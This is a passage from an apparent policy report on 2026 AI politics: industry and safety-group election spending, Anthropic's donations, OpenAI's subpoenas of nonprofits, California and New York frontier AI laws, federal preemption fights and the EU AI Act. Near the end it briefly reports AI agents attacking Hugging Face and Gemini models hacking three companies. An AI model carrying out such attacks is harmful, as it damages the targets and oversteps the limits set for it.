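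Curi's figure is larger than Gage's, despite being earlier, because it includes gifts from individuals. Public First's total is harder to reconcile with the election records. A group can spend money on policy advertising, organising or grants to allies without reporting any of it as an independent expenditure, and the donor's terms legally barred $40 million of what Public First Action raised from going to elections. Public First also gave $3 million in October to another committee, which was supporting the California politician Scott Wiener. Public First might count that gift as its own spending, while the election records list it under the committee that bought the advertisements. These differences could plausibly explain the gap, but they also mean that the $63 million should not be compared with Leading the Future's independent expenditures.

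Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026. But by mid-October, it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. The other $75 million or so probably includes pledges that donors never paid and spending on staff, polling and issue advertising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter.

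Money can also influence politicians without being spent, like the boycott threats in Daubanes and Rochet's model. A candidate who saw what Leading the Future did to Bores might avoid the subject of AI, and no election record would show it. The threat seems to have drawn money to the other side as well as frightening candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates who took AI risks seriously because he feared that others would be scared off the subject. Public First's organisers also attribute their surge in donations to anger at pro-industry spending.

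The labels hide differences within each side. Tomorrow Together, which Gage includes in the $44.4 million, is led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and all six of its targets were Republicans. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors, and it wants to make accepting the industry's donations a liability for politicians. Neither group is mainly concerned with the catastrophic risks that worry Coefficient and Anthropic. On the other side, Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

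Even with these qualifications, safety advocates were not the poorer side in federal elections in 2026. But if the Campaign Legal Center's figure is right, the industry's donors gave political groups around $140 million, excluding Anthropic's $40 million. That is well above what the safety side is known to have raised, so opponents had more money to draw on and chose, or felt forced, to leave much of it unused. Leading the Future has said it will return in 2028. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders gave it $25 million each, could easily pay for a much larger campaign.

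### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic, the largest known donor to Public First Action, sells the technology that the group wants the government to regulate. It gave the group $20 million in February and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Both gifts are for public education and policy work, and their terms forbid using them to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)).

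The restriction may matter less than it seems. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can use the gift to pay for all its planned education and move the other $15 million to elections, doubling its election budget without breaking the gift's terms. The gift may also raise the legal limit on what the group can spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) can't make elections its main activity, which lawyers commonly take to mean less than half of its spending, so spending more on education lets it spend more on elections. Nothing public shows whether Public First Action did this.

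Environmentalists have faced a similar conflict of interest. Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from people at Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign against coal power. Gas companies stood to gain when coal plants closed. The campaign's evidence about coal smoke was sound, but the money gave the club a reason to say less about the harm from gas drilling. The club stopped taking the money in 2010, but the public learned of the donations only in 2012. Anthropic, by contrast, announced its gifts to Public First, which makes it easier for others to check how Public First uses them.

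One worry is that Anthropic's money will buy rules that suit Anthropic. In its July statement, the company asks for government powers to verify companies' safety claims, fine violators and, ultimately, slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The export controls and the action against distillation would hold back Chinese competitors that sell cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's products. These measures may be good policy, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want them even if they weren't.

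Leading the Future's supporters make the broader charge that regulation protects established companies, an argument similar to Stigler's. If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Whether a rule favours large companies in this way depends on how lawmakers write it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the cost falls on larger companies, including Anthropic. A power to block dangerous models would also apply first to the few companies that can build them.

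To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, critics would need evidence that Anthropic's money moved policy away from the public interest. Public First's aims closely match Anthropic's, but that is presumably because the company chose to fund a group that already agreed with it.

The other worry is that advocates are deferential, which would show in what they do not ask for. Anthropic's proposals would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model but do not include a halt to building more powerful ones. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that AI safety as a whole invests too much in friendly relations with leading developers and too little in holding them to account publicly. Coefficient has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and one of its largest early grants, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Young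 researchers want mentors at the big companies and may later want jobs there, so they have reasons to be careful about criticising those companies.

Some of Douglas's evidence is second-hand, such as his understanding that Constellation, a shared office for safety researchers, withdrew access from a group it considered too adversarial. Coefficient's record on pause campaigns is firmer evidence, but money is not the only possible explanation. A funder with no ties to any company might also conclude that a pause was unachievable or that campaigning for one would cause a backlash. Douglas thinks a movement needs both cooperation and adversarial advocacy, and that careers and funding push too many people towards cooperation.

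Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The financial ties could soon become much stronger. In September 2026, Anthropic was valued at close to $1 trillion and was preparing to go public. Many of its founders and employees plan to give away much of their wealth, and Coefficient says it is preparing for a possible wave of new donations. If these donors set aside shares worth 1% of the company, they would have about $10 billion to give. A law that halved Anthropic's value would then cost the causes they support about $5 billion, and staff at the groups they fund would notice this even if nobody threatened them.

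The argument for accepting Anthropic's money also starts from the fact that the company is rich and has its own interests. Campaigners tend to do better when an industry is divided, as with GM food in Europe and furniture in California. Anthropic's position makes it harder for other developers to claim that safety rules would destroy the industry, since one of its most successful companies is asking for them. Its money also helped Public First match Leading the Future within months, which small donors probably could not have done.

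Employees of AI companies are a less compromised source of support than the companies themselves. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, has said that the group received donations from staff at OpenAI, Google and other companies. Brockman funds the group's opponents, so an OpenAI employee who donates to it is taking some risk at work, which suggests sincerity. But many of these donors still own shares in AI companies, and might favor rules that make the companies safer over rules that stop them from growing.

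This kind of alliance is safest when the donor and the public want the same thing and the group could survive a quarrel with the donor. Public First Action had raised at least $100 million by late July, counting Anthropic's second gift, so Anthropic had supplied at most 40%, which would still be a large share to lose. The group doesn't publish a list of its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest came from people with a financial stake in Anthropic.

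### Subpoenas and political attacks

Companies can also weaken advocates by making their work more expensive. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Encode, a nonprofit with only a few staff, had co-sponsored SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which was then still a bill. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and people outside a lawsuit can receive one. OpenAI issued this one in the lawsuit Elon Musk had brought to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure. According to NBC News, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

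OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was secretly funding or coordinating the groups that opposed its restructuring. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. The question about funding was reasonable because companies have secretly funded advocacy groups before, as flame retardant makers did in California. Encode and another recipient, the Midas Project, said that Musk had not funded them.

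The explanation fits some of the demands better than others. OpenAI also asked Encode for its documents about SB 53, a state AI safety bill that had little to do with who was paying for Musk's lawsuit. The Midas Project had not filed a brief in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers later refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

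Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand like this costs a large company very little and can occupy a small nonprofit's staff for weeks. The demand did not stop SB 53, which the governor signed the next month, and the publicity embarrassed OpenAI. If it led any groups to avoid criticising the company, that would be much harder to see.

Older campaign groups have faced far larger legal threats. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million to the pipeline company Energy Transfer over protests near the Standing Rock reservation. The judge later reduced the sum to about $345 million. Greenpeace denied the company's claims and said the lawsuit was meant to silence it. Greenpeace has a membership built up over decades and sister organisations in other countries to help it through such a case. An AI safety group with five employees and two main donors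 might have to close long before a jury reached a verdict.

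## What outside pressure has changed in AI law and elections

SB 53, the bill Encode was defending when it received OpenAI's subpoena, was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. The governor had vetoed a tougher bill the year before.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, with Encode and two other advocacy groups as sponsors. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack causing mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

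OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. In August Wiener dropped a planned state agency and restricted the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His criticism is reasonable, but he was also under pressure from the state's most important industry, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

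When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of academics to propose something better. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener expanded SB 53, which had been a smaller bill, to include similar measures, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
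| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty not to release a model that is unreasonably dangerous | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
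| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 mostly turns voluntary promises into legal obligations. Leading developers had already agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish plans for handling severe risks. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its plan breaks the law. But the company writes the plan, so the threat of a fine also gives it a reason to promise less. The fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue.

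The law has given campaigners something specific to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, calling the framework's wording ambiguous. The complaint would have had no legal force if the framework had been only a voluntary promise.

The failed campaign for SB 1047 probably contributed to SB 53, because the veto led directly to the expert report. SB 53's narrower text and Anthropic's endorsement also helped. Advocates gave up the audits and the duty of care, the two parts of SB 1047 most likely to stop a company from releasing something dangerous.

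### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept in the bill a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul waited six months while technology companies lobbied against the bill, then proposed replacing most of it with California's text. In December she signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the sponsors agreed.

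The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Companies that already comply with SB 53 will find most of the New York law cheap to follow. That weakens the industry's complaint about having to obey 50 different sets of rules and gives companies less reason to fight for repeal. Leading the Future campaigned to keep the RAISE Act's co-author out of Congress, but according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the group now cites its support for the act as proof that it does not oppose all state laws.

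### The fights over preemption

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Days earlier, the clause's main champion, Ted Cruz, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Children's safety groups and conservative activists attacked the deal, Blackburn withdrew from it, and Cruz, who no longer had the votes, joined the majority. If the deal had held, the vote might have been close.

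AI safety groups had campaigned against the clause, but so had 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Many of these opponents were defending state powers or children's safety and had no known position on catastrophic risks. The coalition's breadth helps explain why it won, but also makes it impossible to say how much the safety groups contributed.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders tried again that November, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill. That failed as well. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order Trump signed in December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according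 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after the order. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Encode AI, Fiefia publicly defied the White House and later won a seat in the state Senate. One candidate's victory is weak evidence that voters rewarded him for this, but it shows that a Republican could defy the White House over AI regulation and still win.

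By June 2026 supporters of preemption were asking for less. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override state laws for three years as part of a federal framework. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that this applies to laws on AI development. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, the proposal had gone from ten years with no federal rules to three years with some, which suggests that the resistance had made preemption harder to obtain.

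Congress had passed no such law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The strictest American action against advanced models came from the executive branch, not from a campaign. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models voluntarily for a government security review. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a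 licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The timing suggests that officials acted on security concerns. In April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model because it was good at hacking. Two years of campaigning had produced laws that require companies to publish plans and report accidents, while officials who were worried about cyberattacks took two models off the market within days of the second one's release. Security may not have been the only motive, because the administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

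Security concerns and advocacy are also hard to separate. According to IAPP, autonomous cyberattacks have driven Congress's interest in AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the hack of Hugging Face when he asked colleagues for serious discussions. Researchers from organisations funded by safety donors helped investigate that hack. Safety researchers had spent years arguing that governments should test models before release. Their arguments may have influenced the responses officials considered, although the researchers did not cause the attacks.

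The restrictions had majority support. The Star-Telegram reports that in a poll taken just before the withdrawal, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of powerful models before release. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, favours regulation. But the government published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so outsiders can't judge whether withdrawing the models prevented any harm or only delayed useful products. An arrangement that depends on officials' discretion can also end when the officials change. SB 53 requires far less, but repealing it would take a vote of the legislature.

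### Alex Bores's defeat

Both networks spent money on Bores's Democratic primary in June, but the result was not a clear verdict on AI rules. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Encode was on Bores's side of the argument, so Calvin had a reason to say this. His account is plausible, but Public First was also buying advertisements for Bores, and candidates may gain support as voters get to know them. If Leading the Future wanted to frighten other politicians, it only partly succeeded, because it defeated Bores but the seat went to another supporter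 of the same law.

### The competitive races in November

According to Gage, Leading the Future entered three competitive races for Congress in the general election and lost all three. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending for Graham range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

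Public First had backed candidates of both parties, hoping to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. The table counts the results Gage lists, excluding safe seats where Leading the Future backed candidates.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Party predicts these results far better than AI policy does. Democrats won every one of these races against Republicans. The only Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was running against an independent. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat, won, and nothing in the results suggests a reason other than party.

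All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Both are newer groups, and both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost in all. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. A national swing that large defeats most Republicans in close races, with or without advertisements about AI. Ten losses were therefore more likely than if each candidate had had a separate, even chance of losing, in which case all ten would lose about once in a thousand elections.

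The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, is a Democrat, so the swing can't explain his defeat. But his defeat is a single case, and local disputes or a strong opponent might explain it.

Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats. Most seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026). In another poll, reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026), voters worried most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue. To estimate the effect of the AI money, a researcher would need to compare Republicans who faced it with similar Republicans in similar districts who did not. Even that comparison could mislead, because groups choose targets who already look weak.

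Win rates have the same problem when industry reports them. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed success in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Primaries give somewhat better evidence because both candidates belong to the same party. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that a group funded mainly by a cryptocurrency billionaire but focused on AI rules spent $977,000 helping Manny Rutinel in his Colorado primary. Rutinel won the primary and then took the seat from a Republican. Bores had far more help but lost his primary. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, will also enter Congress in January, from a safely Democratic seat in San Francisco.

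The elections could change policy even if the advertisements changed few votes, because politicians who had feared the industry's money saw its candidates lose. If they conclude that voters punish politicians who side with the AI industry, they may act on that belief whether or not it is true.

### The votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They voted against the industry on 40 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Several Ohio towns banned large data centres outright, while others banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters in Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, also voted to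 remove the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the site.

These results owe less to the national swing, because no party was on the ballot. Organised opponents mattered. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, helped ten cities and villages seek restrictions and won in all ten. Several Ohio measures passed with about 70% of the vote or more. In a town split evenly between the parties, a 70% majority requires support from at least 40% of each party's voters.

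But the 40 out of 41 figure doesn't come from a random sample of towns, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and towns that welcome a data centre have little reason to hold a vote. Still, in a national NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' concerns. These are mainly different from the risks that worry AI safety groups. A ban on building data centres in Piqua does not test a model trained elsewhere. Similar bans in enough places might slow AI development, and Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. However, slowing every kind of AI is a blunt way to reduce catastrophic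 risk, and companies might build in other states or countries instead.

The exit poll also asked how much AI and data centres had influenced people's choice of candidate for Congress, and 56% called the influence major or crucial. That probably overstates the issue's importance, because people tend to say yes when asked whether something mattered, and the question combined AI with data centres.

### Whether voters divide by party

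Most Americans in both parties want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% in favour in October, six points more than in December 2025. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of likely voters, found that large majorities in both parties put safety ahead of innovation, and Fox News (2026) found similar agreement that protecting the public should come first. The older figures in the table are from Pew Research Center surveys, as Mahoning Matters reports them.

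| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Mahoning Matters |
| The same | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Mahoning Matters |
| Protecting the public should come first | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Want more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
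| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The gaps on regulation are between 6 and 13 points, compared with 56 points on whether the government should do more about climate change. The polls use different questions, so the 2026 rows can't show whether the gap is growing. The size of the gap also depends heavily on wording. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports AI Policy Institute figures in which 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release.

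Pew asked the same question in 2023 and 2025. Republicans became less worried over that period while Democrats became more worried, so the parties' agreement in 2025 may have been temporary. If both trends had continued at the same pace, about 56% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans would be more concerned than excited by 2027. But the 2026 polls on regulation do not suggest that Republicans have lost interest, so the trend may well have stopped.

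The parties differ more when a question mentions other countries. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters especially wanted to keep a lead over China. A domestic testing law would therefore probably divide voters less than an international treaty to pause development.

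Republicans and Democrats are diverging faster in their attitudes to the people and companies involved. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Pew Research Center (2025) found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well in late 2025. Some of that gap must reflect who was president, so it could reverse under a Democrat, as could the very large gap over Trump's own policy.

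### Whether politicians do

Congress has held too few votes on AI safety to show a trend. The 99–1 vote was about state powers, and the May 2025 House vote was on an entire tax and spending bill. The evidence from bill sponsorship is mixed. Obernolte and Trahan are from different parties, as are Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed in 2025 that developers submit advanced models for federal testing.

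Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most radical bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and any system with the "precursor" traits it lists, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*'s article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. This matters for the quality of regulation because a precursor test broad enough to catch a dangerous system early may also catch many useful ones. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

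Campaigning has become more partisan than lawmaking. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted AI regulation and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue, which gives them a reason to keep raising it. House Democrats are also planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP.

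Republicans are divided. The White House and party leaders have pushed for preemption, while many governors and state legislators have resisted it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits in September, but still lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium. Many voters also do not yet see AI regulation as a partisan issue. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Trump, 22% of each party's supporters said she would have done about the same. For immigration, the figures were 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans.

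### The European Union's AI Act

Europe has stricter rules for advanced models than any American state, and advocates won them largely by working within the legislative process. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included little about general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute and other groups urged lawmakers to cover them, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the omission hard to defend. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect their own AI companies, but a compromise kept the rules. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024.

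Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to document their general-purpose models. For the most powerful models, companies must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs to this group. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

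A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. This resembles tripartism, although companies could send more staff and campaign groups got no power to enforce the code. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

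The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rules work. The Act's rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing were due that month, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies and the US government had pressed Europe to loosen its rules, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. A short delay may therefore have improved the rules for sensitive uses, while giving companies that want weaker rules more time to ask for them.

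## Which earlier findings carry over to AI

People who want to halt AI development often look to the European campaign against GM food. One of them, Harrison (2023), spent two to four hours on each of several technologies for *Efficacy of AI Activism*, to see whether societies have ever rejected one. In a longer companion study, Harrison examined whether protests like those against GM crops could bring about an American pause in AI development. That study draws on 70 to 80 hours of research on GM crops, a survey of six historians and another ten hours of research on social movements.

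Six historians can catch errors in a history, but their answers can't show what historians in general think. If four of the six had favoured one explanation, the share of all such historians who favour it could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%, even if the six were a random sample. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in several AI protests. Even so, the study cautiously concluded that a pause was possible but difficult in the short run, mainly because no party in power wanted one.

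Parts of the study are out of date. In 2023 it was unclear whether any American politician supported a pause, but Sanders and Casar have since introduced a bill for one. The study also described biotechnology companies as having lobbied harder than AI companies, citing more than $140 million in American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or roughly $25 million a year. Large technology companies now spend nearly that much a quarter, though on many subjects besides AI. The study examines only how the GM campaigners won. Harrison later agreed with a reader that Europe had over-regulated GM crops, so an AI campaign that succeeded in the same way could also lead to over-regulation.

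### How AI differs from the earlier cases

| | GM food | Toxic chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm with victims | None confirmed from eating it | Yes, often decades late | Rare accidents | Hacking and harm to some users, but not the catastrophes many campaigners fear |
| Can customers refuse it? | Yes, through supermarkets | Sometimes | Hardly | Hardly |
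| Can one country act alone? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | On use at home, but not on models built abroad |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Slowly, though companies switch to similar chemicals | Over decades | Within months |
| Whom must the rules bind? | A few seed companies | Thousands of firms | Dozens of utilities | A handful of leading developers, for now |
| Where do worried experts work? | Mostly outside the industry | Mostly in universities and government | In outside groups and at the regulator | Often at the developers |

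AI did visible damage in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). But outsiders relied on the developers to reveal most of this. The public learned only in August how much worse the Hugging Face attack was than OpenAI's first announcements had implied (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

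In the Chinese experiment, public complaints were effective against violations that meters had already recorded. That finding should carry over to duties that outsiders can check, such as whether a developer reported an incident on time. We can't infer from it whether campaigns about extinction would work, because nobody can measure that risk the way meters measure pollution. Auditors could eventually measure the oil in Shell's tanks, but they can't audit an AI model that doesn't exist yet, so the warning from Brent Spar applies more strongly to AI.

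A shocking event can also give campaigners more influence even if it provides no evidence for their claims. Mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against GM soya, although the two were unrelated. An AI scandal unrelated to catastrophic risk could similarly increase support for a pause.

Of the earlier successes, the supermarket campaign carries over least well to AI. A British chain could drop GM soya at almost no cost, but the GM study gives three reasons why boycotts are unlikely to stop AI development: developers aren't building models for short-run profit, AI is in too many products to avoid, and many models are free. The first reason has weakened now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Campaigners could then put pressure on it before shareholder meetings, although most people who buy the shares will want the growth that campaigners hope to slow.

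Employees can refuse more effectively than customers. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Towns can refuse too, as the votes on data centres showed, but they can only reject a building, not an AI model. As with the supermarkets, campaigners need an ally who loses little by refusing.

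In 1999 five European governments could keep new GM crops out of the whole EU without persuading anyone else. A government would find it harder to keep AI out. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400%, according to the GM study. The country would also remain exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere. The United States may be an exception because it has so much control over advanced chips, and according to the study it could impose a temporary halt alone. But American politicians would probably object that China had not stopped. The Senate voted 95–0 against a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, which seems a more relevant precedent for an AI pause than the European halt.

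AI also changes faster than anything campaigners have tried to regulate before. Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The EPA took ten years to write its asbestos ban. Durability is therefore a weaker measure of success for AI rules, because a rule that survives for fifty years, as the DDT ban has, might regulate the wrong thing for most of that time. The trouble with regulating PFAS one at a time is likely to recur with AI. A rule that identifies developers by revenue should stay useful longer than one that identifies models by the number of calculations used in training.

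Regulators have a few frontier developers to watch rather than thousands of factories. They will deal with the same companies for years, which gives both cooperation and capture time to develop. Olson's point that small groups organise easily applies to an industry this small, though so far its members have funded opposite sides. The number of developers could grow. Some, in China and elsewhere, publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model. Regulators cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

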